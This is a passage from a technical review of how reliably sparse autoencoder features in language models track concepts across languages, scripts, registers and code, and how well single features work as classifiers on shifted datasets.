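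A second problem is that the sentence may not contain the concept in the label. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the others, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions even though the sentence didn't contain the concept. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. These misses show that the label is incomplete, not that the feature loses its concept in Serbian.

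Multiplying the miss rates by 0.58 to correct for this would be a mistake, because nobody checked the sentences on which the features did fire, and the labelled concept may be missing from just as many of those. To measure a true miss rate, someone must judge each sentence for the concept before anyone looks at the feature.

When one feature misses a concept, the model may still represent it, because another feature with a broader or narrower meaning may fire instead, as happens in feature absorption. This makes no difference to someone who monitors a single feature, but it could change the answer for someone who wants to know whether the model recognises the concept in Serbian.

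Karne's paraphrase results are the study's closest test of register. In English, the features miss 7 to 15% of paraphrases, which gives a minimum for how much a change of register might disturb them. This minimum is probably low, because each paraphrase had to stay close to the original in length and keep its names, numbers and technical terms, while rewriting a news report as a statute would change much more.

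### Features tied to one language

Karne removed labels that described a language or a script. Other researchers went looking for the features behind such labels. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by a monolinguality score, using the same 100 sentences from a version of FLORES in ten languages. If $\mu_i^L$ is the average activation of feature $i$ over the tokens of language $L$, and $K$ is the number of languages, the score is

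$$\nu_i^L = \mu_i^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_i^I$$

For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B has an average activation of 16.5 on Chinese and 1.1 on the other nine languages, so its score for Chinese is about 15.4. A feature for a topic such as football or floods would score near zero, because the sentences are translations of each other.

The score can hide a feature's activation on a second language. The same feature averages 4.7 on Japanese, more than a quarter of its level on Chinese, but this barely affects the score because the formula averages Japanese with languages where the feature doesn't activate. The feature may be responding partly to characters that Chinese and Japanese share. The score also measures only the size of activations, not how many Chinese texts the feature fires on.

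These features respond to the surrounding words as well as the word itself. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its translation. A Spanish feature that was barely active on a French or Korean noun by itself became more active when the noun followed Spanish words. The French and Korean features became less active on nouns in their own languages in that context. A text that mixes languages can therefore give different results from a text in either language alone.

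The researchers then removed the top two features for each language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They did this by subtracting from the model's activations $x$ the part that lies along the feature's direction $d$, scaled to length 1:

$$x' = x - d\,(d^{\top}x)$$

Removing the features made predictions much worse in the target language and changed them far less in the others. In some layers, removing both French features together worsened French predictions more than the two separate removals combined. Spanish predictions also got worse in some layers, and in six of them the second-ranked "French" feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

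This is good evidence that the model uses these directions mainly for one language. It is weaker evidence about when the features activate, because the subtraction changes $x$ wherever $x$ has a nonzero component along $d$, including at tokens where the feature is inactive.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used firing rates instead of average activations, and 15 languages instead of ten. To measure how specific a feature is, they divide its firing rate in each language by the sum of its rates in all of them, which gives shares $p_1$ to $p_{15}$, and calculate the entropy:

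$$-\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k$$

The result is 0 for a feature that fires in one language only, and $\ln 15$, or about 2.7, for one that fires equally in all of them. They counted a feature as language-specific if it met three conditions:

- It fires on more than 10% of the tokens in some language.
- It fires on at least 98% of the example texts in some language.
- In every other language, its firing rate per token is less than half of its highest rate.

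In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 features out of about two million qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse mainly at that language, except in the case of English. Counting the features that fired for each language identified a text's language almost as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool.

The third condition allows features that are only loosely language-specific. For example, a feature that fires on 80% of French tokens and 39% of Spanish tokens would pass. The second condition is so strict that any feature that passes it is almost certainly a context detector, because one that fires on 98% of the texts in a language can't depend much on what the texts are about.

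This makes some of the study's labels hard to believe. Andrylie and colleagues describe two Korean features as dedicated to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. If these features passed the rule, they fire on nearly every Korean text in a collection of more than a thousand, and very few of those texts can be about King Sejong. The labels probably describe only the texts that activate the features most strongly, which would make them context artefacts.

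The same applies to the study's most interesting finding about register. In layer 15, one English feature is labeled as responding to conversational and narrative fragments, and another to formal or factual writing. Their strongest examples fit these labels. The conversational feature's examples include a transcript beginning "yeah yeah glad to see y'all", and the formal feature's include instructions for handling classified reports. But if both features met the 98% condition in English, then both fire on almost all English texts, formal and conversational, so whether they fire would distinguish English from other languages but not one register of English from another. They may still differ in how strongly they fire or on which words, which could be tested by comparing activations on matched texts in the two registers.

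### When a language changes its script

A feature specific to Hindi should fire on Hindi in any script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) by using a standard program to convert FLORES+ sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. They used the entropy method to find the features associated with each language, first in its usual script and then in romanised text, and compared the two sets.

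The Jaccard overlap between the sets was typically below 0.3, and it stayed low from the first layer to the last. Romanised text's overlap with the model's English features was also close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. When the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence but kept the script, the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Japanese, but was lower for several languages in Latin script.

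A model that couldn't read romanised Hindi might produce the same result. To check, Verma and colleagues had the models translate romanised text. The larger ones, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, did this fairly well, but their language features still barely overlapped between scripts.

Karne and Verma and colleagues compare different features, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Karne found that changing the script disturbs features less than changing anything else, but that study counts every feature that fires at the last token, including features for airports and diseases. Verma and colleagues count only features that a test has selected for firing more on certain languages. These features fire often but are a small minority of the dictionary, so a change of script could replace nearly all of them and leave most other features unchanged.

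Their method also makes the difference look larger. They selected the features for each script separately, so a feature that just qualifies in one script and just fails in the other counts as completely different. People ordinarily write Serbian in Latin script, whereas a program's romanisation of Chinese or Hindi may look unlike anything people write. The models also differed in size. Running both comparisons on the same model with the same Serbian sentences could settle much of this.

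The results do agree that a feature may be detecting a script when it appears to detect a language, and that a test using only the language's usual script can't show which. If Hindi was tested only in Devanagari, its usual script, an accurate label for the feature would be "Hindi in Devanagari".

### Languages that activate more features

These comparisons are harder to interpret if one language activates more features than another. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, a report on a community project, reports how many features are active in 61 languages in Tiny Aya, a small model designed for more than 70. The authors trained an SAE with 16,384 features on one late layer and ran about a thousand FLORES sentences per language through it. An average token activated about 645 features in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati.

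Even without Irish and Welsh, which are extreme cases, the densest languages activate about 2.4 times as many features per token as Gujarati. How finely the model splits words doesn't seem to explain this. The languages whose words are split the most, such as Gujarati, tend to have slightly fewer active features per token. Counting features per character instead moves Gujarati from last place to around the middle. The authors don't know what a higher count means, and suggest that the SAE may describe some languages with more, weaker features.

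The differences badly distorted their first attempt to find language-specific features. They had called a feature specific to a language if at least 60% of its firing was in that language, and by that rule 752 of the 941 features they found were Irish. In a comparison of two languages, for example, a feature that had no special connection to Irish and just followed the average for each language would do $645/(645+143)$, or 82%, of its firing in Irish. After they gave every language an equal share of the total firing, 226 language-specific features remained, 93 of them Irish.

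Density also changes how much two languages overlap by chance. If a text in one language activates $a$ features and a text in another activates $b$, out of a dictionary of $M$, and if every feature were equally likely to fire, they would share about $ab/M$ features. The expected Jaccard index would be roughly

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{ab/M}{a + b - ab/M}$$

The index can be at most the smaller count divided by the larger. If we treat each average for Tiny Aya as if it described a single text, we get the following.

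| Languages | Active features | Jaccard by chance | Highest possible Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Gujarati | 143 and 90 | 0.003 | 0.63 |
| English and Irish | 143 and 645 | 0.007 | 0.22 |
| Irish and Welsh | 645 and 398 | 0.015 | 0.62 |

Chance overlap is about twice as high between English and Irish as between English and Gujarati, but the highest possible overlap is much lower. Even if every feature that fired on an English token also fired on its Irish counterpart, the overlap would be only 0.22, which a reader might mistake for evidence that the model keeps the two languages apart. Real chance overlap is much higher than these chance figures because some features fire on almost everything. Karne's unrelated sentences, for example, had an overlap of 0.13. Researchers therefore need to measure chance overlap separately for each pair of languages, using unrelated texts.

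A test of a single feature has the same problem. A feature picked at random has a 3.9% chance of firing on an average Irish token and a 0.5% chance on a Gujarati one. The difference becomes much larger if firing anywhere in the text counts as a hit. Under the unrealistic assumption that tokens are independent, the random feature would fire at least once in 70% of 30-token Irish texts and 15% of Gujarati ones. A feature labelled "eviction" could therefore have a much lower miss rate in Irish than in Gujarati without being any better at recognising evictions.

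Firing rates on unrelated text show how much of a difference comes from density. In Karne's study, the features at layer 53 fire on 4.7% of unrelated sentences in Serbian Latin and 3.7% in Serbian Cyrillic, a difference of one percentage point. The difference is nine points on sentences with the same meaning, so a general tendency to fire less on Cyrillic can explain only a small part of it.

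## Generating new examples and rewriting them in another register

Researchers who need the same content in several registers can have a language model write the texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used one in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* to write new test texts for thousands of features. Their test doesn't compare registers or languages, but changing its instructions would turn it into a test of registers.

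### Testing a feature on new texts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found it hard to measure how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label, because it is difficult to generate unbiased text about a concept and the feature may represent something narrower than the label. They settled for a basic check, which showed that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

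Tian and colleagues get round the second difficulty by leaving the label out:

1. They search 2 million tokens of text for 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample that favours stronger activations. They cut each passage to the firing token and ten tokens on either side.
2. They show these excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for new texts that would activate the same feature.
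3. They run ten of the new texts through the original model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of them on which it fires.

In early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Sensitivity measures how often a feature fires on texts that resemble its own examples. All the test texts contain the concept, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate, and a feature that fired on every text would score 1.

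The main results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity score is based on only ten texts, so some low scores will be due to chance. But if every feature had an 86% chance of firing on each text, about the average for SAEs of this size, only about ten of the 1,347 would be expected to score 0.5 or less.

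The texts may also have failed because they were poor imitations. To check, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with excerpts that had activated it. They also judged 24 real excerpts and 16 texts written for other features, without knowing which was which. They called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real excerpts, and rated all 16 texts for other features as weakly related or unrelated. The samples are small and one author helped with the judging, but the failed texts seem to be good imitations. They may still lack some narrower property that the feature tracks and the judges didn't notice.

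A few failures probably occur because the word meant to activate the feature comes too early in the text. In about 30% of the generated texts, no more than five tokens precede that word, and these texts fail more often. This may explain three of the eight zero scores among interpretable features.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, perhaps partly because a more specific feature fires instead. A comparison between registers should therefore use the same SAE throughout.

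These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and any that failed to activate on more than 10% of its shortened excerpts. The two filters removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. The researchers say that this favours common features and simple ones. The second filter is more worrying for a study of registers, because it would probably remove a feature that activates on an eviction in a novel only when the excerpt includes the whole scene.

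The test also stays within the register of the original examples. GPT-4.1-mini is prompted to avoid "new types of variation not present in the example set". For one feature in the appendix, which responds to the word "resource", the printed examples and the new texts are all about computing. A score of 1 would not show whether the feature fires on "resource" in a mining report.

### Rewriting the same content in four registers

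To compare registers, the instruction has to be the opposite one, to keep the meaning and change the register. A researcher takes a text on which the feature fires and has a model rewrite it as statute, journal prose, fiction and conversation. Each register also needs a version that keeps the setting but leaves out the concept. For eviction, one set might look like this:

| Register | With the concept | Without it |
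|---|---|---|
| Statute | Where a tenant owes two months' rent, the landlord may recover possession of the dwelling. | Where a tenant owes two months' rent, the landlord may charge interest on the sum owed. |
| Journal prose | Landlords recovered possession in most tenancies with two months' arrears. | Landlords charged interest in most tenancies with two months' arrears. |
| Fiction | They owed two months, so the man took their keys and waited while she packed. | They owed two months, so the man wrote a figure in his book and said he'd be back on Friday. |
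| Conversation | Yeah, they got kicked out. Two months behind on the rent. | Yeah, they got charged extra. Two months behind on the rent. |

With enough sets like this, the middle column gives a hit rate for each register and the right-hand column gives a false-alarm rate. A feature for unpaid rent would fire on all eight texts, so its hit rates would be perfect and only the false alarms would reveal the mistake. A feature that fires on any text in these registers would give the same result. Adding texts on an unrelated subject, such as fishing quotas, would distinguish the two features.

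A model can rewrite a text as a statute without a label for the concept being tested. But someone has to decide what the concept is before a model can write a version that leaves it out, so the test still needs some labels.

Rewriting a text changes feature activations even when the register stays the same, as Karne's English paraphrases showed. If the original is a news report, the set should therefore include a second news report with the same meaning. The effect of legal register is then the miss rate on the statutes minus the miss rate on the rewritten news.

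The LessWrong series came closest to this test, but it did not measure hits and false alarms for a named concept.

### Why register is harder to isolate than script

Unlike converting Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin letters, which keeps every word, rewriting a text in another register changes its words and grammar, and often what it claims.

Legal drafting adds conditions. *Law Smells* (2021), a study of problematic patterns in legislation, describes laws in which a consequence applies only if a long list of conditions holds, some of which have conditions of their own. A realistic statute on eviction would define arrears, set a notice period and exempt certain tenants. Including these provisions gives the rewrite content that the news report lacked, but without them it may not read like a statute.

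Even so, legal style is partly separable from legal content. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) gave 200 people the details of crimes such as arson and bribery and asked them to write either a law against the crime or a story about someone committing it. Centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "A tenant who owes two months' rent must leave", appeared in 48.1% of sentences in the laws and 5.8% in the stories.

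A law and a story also differ in content, because a law gives a rule and a story describes an event. In a further experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or a description of it as a tour guide might give visitors, so both texts gave a rule. The difference was smaller but still large, at 54.6% for laws and 25.7% for descriptions. Legal register therefore changes sentence structure even when the rule stays the same, which makes a law and its description a better pair for testing features than a law and a story.

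Fiction has the reverse problem, because it often implies what a report would state. A novelist can have a man take the keys and leave the reader to infer the eviction. If a feature fires on the news report but misses the novel, it may be sensitive to fictional style, or it may need someone to state the eviction outright. Varying both separates the two explanations:

| | Eviction stated | Eviction implied |
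|---|---|---|
| News | The landlord evicted the family on Tuesday. | Two months behind on the rent, the family handed over their keys on Tuesday. |
| Novel | "He's evicted us," she said, and sat down on the suitcase. | The man counted the keys, said no more about the rent and watched her carry the suitcase out. |

A feature that fails to activate on both texts on the right responds only to explicit statements, whatever the register. If it fails to activate on both novels, it is sensitive to whether the text is fiction. The same design works for statutes, where a drafter can write "evict the tenant" or "recover possession of the dwelling".

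### Checking the rewrites

Karne's validators judged separately whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and whether it read naturally. A study of registers should also ask readers which register the text belongs to. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling*, had three models write stories to explain legal doctrines. People with a background in law rated the stories for 20 doctrines on qualities such as readability, relevance and completeness, and LLaMA 2 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on most of these qualities. But 8 of LLaMA 2's 20 "stories" were just definitions in plain language. The ratings didn't reflect this because the raters weren't asked whether each text was a story.

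A blind check could work as follows:

- Readers who know the register see each rewrite without the original, mixed with real texts from that register. They say what kind of text it is and whether it reads naturally.
- Other readers see the original and the rewrite side by side and judge whether the meaning is the same.
- A third group reads each text alone and decides whether the concept is present, including in the versions that should lack it.
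- Nobody who judges the texts knows whether the feature fired on them.

Some texts need at least two readers because people disagree. Karne's two Serbian validators had an agreement score of only 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the two English validators agreed completely. Before the human check, Karne discarded paraphrases that a program scored as too different in meaning from the original. This filter is riskier for register rewrites, because it could reject those that change register the most.

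Even a rewrite that passes may not be typical of its register. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models*, had seven open models write English conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. For each text they counted 67 properties of wording and grammar from Biber's work on register, and compared the human and model-written texts with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If $k$ is the similarity between two texts' counts, $h$ and $h'$ are human texts, $m$ and $m'$ are model-written ones, and a bar means an average over pairs, it is

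$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(h,h')} + \overline{k(m,m')} - 2\,\overline{k(h,m)}$$

The measure is near zero when texts from different groups are as alike as texts from the same group. It was also calculated between random samples of the human texts to see how large it gets by chance. Every model's writing differed from human writing in every register, and the larger models weren't consistently closer to it. Newer models may do better.

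Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 models with human writers in English and Czech. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts, the models imitated human style better in English than in Czech, and narrative style was relatively easy for them to imitate. Models without instruction training generally imitated genres better than those with it. This is a problem for rewriting texts on request, which requires a model that follows instructions.

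A feature that doesn't fire on a rewritten statute may therefore be reacting to the model's style instead of the legal register. Having the same model write every version, including the news report, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model may imitate news better than legislation. It helps to also test the feature on real statutes about eviction. If it fires on those but not on the rewrites, the failure comes from the rewrites and not from the legal register. The 67 counts can also show whether the rewrites as a group resemble real statutes, though the counts are only stable for texts of about 400 tokens or more.

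### Texts that already come in pairs

Pairs written by people avoid the problem of model style, but each type holds different things fixed. Martínez and colleagues' published data includes hundreds of laws and stories, written by non-lawyers about only a handful of crimes. MIT News reports that in an earlier experiment by the same team, people understood and remembered a legal text better after the researchers replaced its centre-embedded clauses with simpler sentences. Other pairs come from medicine, encyclopedias and literature.

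| Pair | What stays roughly the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Law and tour guide's description | The rule and its punishment | Purpose and audience, as well as style |
| Law and crime story | The details of the crime | A rule becomes an event |
| Legal text and version without centre-embedding | The legal content | Little beyond sentence structure, so this is only part of a register change |
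| Medical review and plain-language summary | The studies and main findings | Length, detail and technical terms |
| English and Simple English Wikipedia | The subject of the article | The facts included, because the two articles aren't direct translations |
| Informal sentence and formal rewrite, from a formality corpus | The meaning of the sentence | Tone, often without any change of situation |
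| Older literature and modernised version | The plot, and sometimes each line | The period of the language |

Jiang and colleagues' dataset pairs definitions of 294 legal doctrines with stories written by a model. The definitions come from Wikipedia, so they read like an encyclopedia rather than a statute. In a sample of 20 doctrines, GPT-4's stories averaged 317 words and the definitions averaged 152. If a feature is counted as active when it fires anywhere in a text, it has about twice as many chances to fire in a story as in a definition.

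### From the tightest control to the loosest

A researcher can more confidently attribute a difference in firing to one cause when the comparison holds more fixed. The table lists the available comparisons, starting with the one that holds the most fixed.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | Other possible causes of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transliteration between two scripts in everyday use, as in Serbian | Words, grammar and meaning | How the model splits words, and how much of each script it saw in training |
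| Romanisation by a program, as with Hindi | Words and word order | The same, plus spellings that people may never use |
| Paraphrase in the same register | Language, register and main facts | Small shifts in meaning |
| Professional translation | Meaning and, usually, register | All the vocabulary and grammar |
| Register rewrite that readers have checked | Language and main facts | Added conditions, unstated facts and the model's style |
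| Existing pair on the same subject | Language and subject | Different facts, lengths and authors |
| Unmatched corpora | At most, the language | Almost anything |

Some pairs of languages with different scripts don't belong near the top. Hindi and Urdu are very similar when spoken, but *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out that their vocabulary differs and that no clean rule converts one script to the other. Comparing them is closer to translation than to transliteration.

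At the bottom of the table, topic changes along with register. For example, in the human corpora that Nieth and colleagues used, the academic texts are all introductions to computational linguistics papers, and the news comes from the BBC.

Checked rewrites and existing pairs are the best options for testing registers. Rewrites carry a model's style, while existing pairs differ in content, so if a feature misses the concept in both rewritten and existing legal text, register becomes a much more likely explanation.

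### Concepts in code

Code needs its own test design because a concept can appear in a program's comments, in the names of its functions and variables, or in what the program does. Software for a landlord might include the comment "evict the tenant" or a function called `evict_tenant`. It might also have neither and still carry out an eviction by cancelling the lease and disabling the door code. A test should put the concept in one of these places at a time, using neutral names and leaving out comments when they aren't the place being tested. The comparison texts should include programs that "evict" old data from memory to make room for new data, since this is a common use of the word in computing.

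Templeton and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. One feature fired on the function name `bar` when the function added numbers but not when it multiplied them. It also fired when `bar` called another function to do the addition. The name was the same each time, so the feature depended on what the code did.

Their best-known example from code is a feature they labelled "code error". They first noticed it when it fired on a Python function in which someone had misspelled the variable `right` as `rihgt`. The feature could have been detecting Python, misspellings or mistakes in code, so the researchers tried other texts. It fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't fire on misspelled words in English prose, so it wasn't a general detector of misspellings. It also fired on code that divided by zero or gave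 a function invalid input, where nothing was misspelled.

This feature activates on misspellings in code but not in prose, and whether that is a failure depends on its label. It would be a failure for a "misspelling" feature but is correct for a "code error" feature. The researchers chose "code error" and added that other features probably cover other kinds of error.

The feature's strongest examples alone wouldn't have shown whether it responds to errors in code or to words about crashing, because several contain names that mention crashing, such as `thisFunctionCrashes` and `hahahaICrash`. The misspelled variable and the division by zero are better evidence that it responds to errors, because there the error lies in what the code does.

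These checks used a few chosen examples and did not measure hit or false-alarm rates. They also leave it uncertain what the feature's weaker activations represent. In the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, one participant considers the possibility that "code error" fits only the largest activations and that the feature does other things at lower ones. Templeton and colleagues found that four other features became less specific as their activation weakened. The test on misspelled prose also does not cover other mistakes in prose, such as a wrong sum in a news report. If the feature fired on those, "code error" would be too narrow a label.

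## Using a feature as a classifier in an unfamiliar domain

A few well-chosen examples can suggest what a feature responds to, but measuring its accuracy takes hundreds of human-labeled texts. Public datasets provide these for many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment is toxic or whether a passage answers a question. Researchers can pick the feature that best predicts the labels in one dataset and then test it on another. Most studies of this kind change the language or the task, and none changes only the register.

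### Turning a feature into a classifier

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the sorted texts through the model, record every feature's value on each text, and choose the feature $i$ that best separates the yes texts from the no texts.
2. Fit a scale $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $s = w z_i + b$ is close to 1 for yes texts and 0 for no texts. The classifier answers yes when $s$ is above 0.5. If $w$ is positive, that happens when $z_i$ is above the cut-off $(0.5 - b)/w$.
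3. Keep $i$, $w$ and $b$ fixed and score the classifier on a different dataset.

The usual comparison is a linear probe, a classifier trained on all $D$ of the model's activations instead of on one feature:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Dx_D + b$$

Before the SAE applies $\sigma$, a feature's value is a weighted sum of the activations, as a linear probe's output is. A one-feature classifier is therefore much like a linear probe restricted to a fixed list of directions, and an unrestricted probe should do better on the training dataset. On other datasets, either could do better. A probe can exploit any quirk of the training dataset that happens to separate the two classes, whereas the SAE learned its directions from general text, before anyone chose a dataset. But choosing the feature that best separates the classes in the training dataset is also a kind of training, and that feature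 may track a quirk too.

Studies report the results in different ways. If half the texts are yes texts, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of no texts that the classifier correctly rejects:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}$$

Here $H$ and $F$ are the hit and false-alarm rates at the classifier's cut-off. Other studies report the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen yes text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

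### What a low score can mean

Suppose someone chooses an eviction feature using news reports, where the best cut-off is 5, and then tests it on statutes. These invented results show three ways the score could fall.

| Cause | Values on the yes texts | Values on the no texts | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off has shifted | 3 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| The task has changed | 8 on evictions (half of them), 0 on mortgage repossessions (the other half) | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
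| The feature misses the concept | 8 on half of the evictions, 0 on the rest | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |

When the cut-off has shifted, the feature still separates the texts perfectly but at lower values, so a new cut-off for statutes would fix the problem. When the task has changed, the feature responds to every eviction, but whoever sorted the statutes also labeled repossessions "yes". The feature itself fails only in the last row.

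Accuracy alone isn't enough to identify any of these causes with certainty. A researcher can detect a shifted cut-off from the AUC, but the AUC is the same for a changed task and a missed concept, so they have to read the texts to tell those two apart.

### Recognising questions that have no answer

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested features for answerability, a model's ability to recognise whether it can answer a question. The study used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 and SAEs with 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. All the questions are in English, so the study doesn't show whether the features hold across languages. Its evidence about registers is indirect, because the datasets differ in format, subject and the reason a question has no answer.

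| Dataset | An answerable question | An unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage contains the answer | The passage is on the subject but lacks the answer |
| IDK | Where the deaths happened, after a sentence about deaths in Singapore | Where an arrest happened, after a sentence that doesn't mention a place |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question with its own passage | A yes/no question with the passage from a similar question |
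| Equations | $n / v$, given $n$ and $v$ | $n \times t$, given $n$ and $u$ |
| Celebrities | The age of Gerard Butler | The age of "Tania Scott", a randomly generated name |

The researchers chose features using 2,000 SQuAD questions, half of them answerable, and measured each feature at the last token. They mostly used $a_i$, the value before the SAE applies its threshold, so a feature could do well in this test without firing. When they used the values after the threshold, fewer features were useful, but the overall results were the same.

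At layer 31, the best features reached about 0.8 accuracy on new SQuAD questions, and linear probes reached about 0.9. Chance can't explain the 0.8, even with so many features searched, because the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 0.55 on 2,000 questions.

Results on the other datasets were uneven. Several features chosen on SQuAD did well on the equations, as did the probe, but both did considerably worse there at layer 20. A few features matched the probe on IDK, the dataset most like SQuAD, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ. Five rewordings of the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference to either method, so small changes of phrasing don't explain the failures.

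Heindrich and colleagues also trained ten linear probes on different random samples of SQuAD. The probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on other datasets varied strongly. A shifted cut-off could explain some of this variation, since two probes with nearly the same direction should rank the texts in nearly the same order. The study reports accuracy but not AUC, so its results can't confirm this.

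### Good features that the selection missed

To check whether a poor result on BoolQ meant that the SAE had no feature for unanswerable yes/no questions, Heindrich and colleagues chose features on each dataset separately. For each dataset, they found a single feature that classified more than 80% of the questions correctly. The SAE therefore had good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, even at layer 20, but they weren't the ones that had done best on SQuAD.

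The study's most important result for anyone testing a feature in a new register is that when a feature chosen on news fails on statutes, the SAE may still have another feature that works on them. The failure is evidence about the chosen feature and the data used to choose it, but not about the whole dictionary.

Combining features didn't solve the problem. The researchers built groups of up to five features, at each step trying each of the 500 best single features with each of the 50 best groups so far. Larger groups did better on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they didn't beat the best single feature. This is not very surprising, because the researchers still used SQuAD to choose the groups, so a feature that is useless on SQuAD had little chance of being included, however well it works on equations. Choosing features on several datasets at once and testing them on a held-out dataset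 would be a fairer way to look for a general feature.

The choice of training dataset also matters. When the researchers chose features on BoolQ instead, results on other datasets often became considerably worse. They suggest this is because BoolQ contains only one type of unanswerable question, made by pairing a question with the wrong passage. A feature that detects this mismatch would do well on BoolQ but have nothing to detect in an equation.

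Heindrich and colleagues conclude that SAEs contain good answerability features that the standard search fails to find. They attribute this to how SAEs are trained and to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. But finding a good feature for each dataset doesn't show that any of them represents answerability. The best feature for the celebrity dataset may respond to famous people, and the best one for the equation dataset may respond to undefined variables. An even simpler feature, one for common names, could separate the celebrity dataset's invented names from many actors' names, because the invented names combine the most common first names and surnames in North America. If each dataset has its own best feature because each poses a different problem, then a feature's poor performance on another dataset reflects a change of task rather than a failure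 of the feature.

### A feature for living rooms, in English and French

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared feature-based classifiers with linear probes and other standard methods on 113 datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For eight of the tasks, they trained classifiers on ordinary texts and tested them on altered ones. They changed the language in three tasks. In another three, they altered how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, harder versions of grammar and logic tests. The feature-based classifiers often did worse than the linear probes on the altered texts.

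One of the tasks is to decide whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not activate on the French one.

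A shifted cut-off can't explain this result, because the AUC doesn't use a cut-off. If a feature is either on or off, its AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + H - F}{2}$$

For a feature that is either on or off, an AUC of 0.99 means that the hit rate is 98 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.64 means a gap of only 28 points. Real activations vary in strength, so these gaps are approximate, but the feature looks context-bound, and its label doesn't indicate this. The task may also have changed slightly in French, which has more than one term for a living room. One of them, "salon", can also mean a trade fair, so a task defined by an English phrase has no exact French version.

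Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant features had caused their classifiers to fail. For three tasks, they took the eight features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for the logic task. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the altered texts, so most of the failure came from the relevant features themselves.

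A high score can also be misleading. One feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while human texts were more likely to end in a space. The feature would probably transfer well to any dataset with the same formatting difference, and this would look like evidence that it detects machine-written text.

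A classifier score can also expose a bad label. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically written label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. A search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

### Toxic comments in five languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used all of an SAE's features together to detect toxic text in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each text, they added up each feature's activation across all tokens, recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on these 1s and 0s. They compared a classifier trained on English with one trained on the test language. They also listed the 20 most important features for each language and measured how much the lists overlapped.

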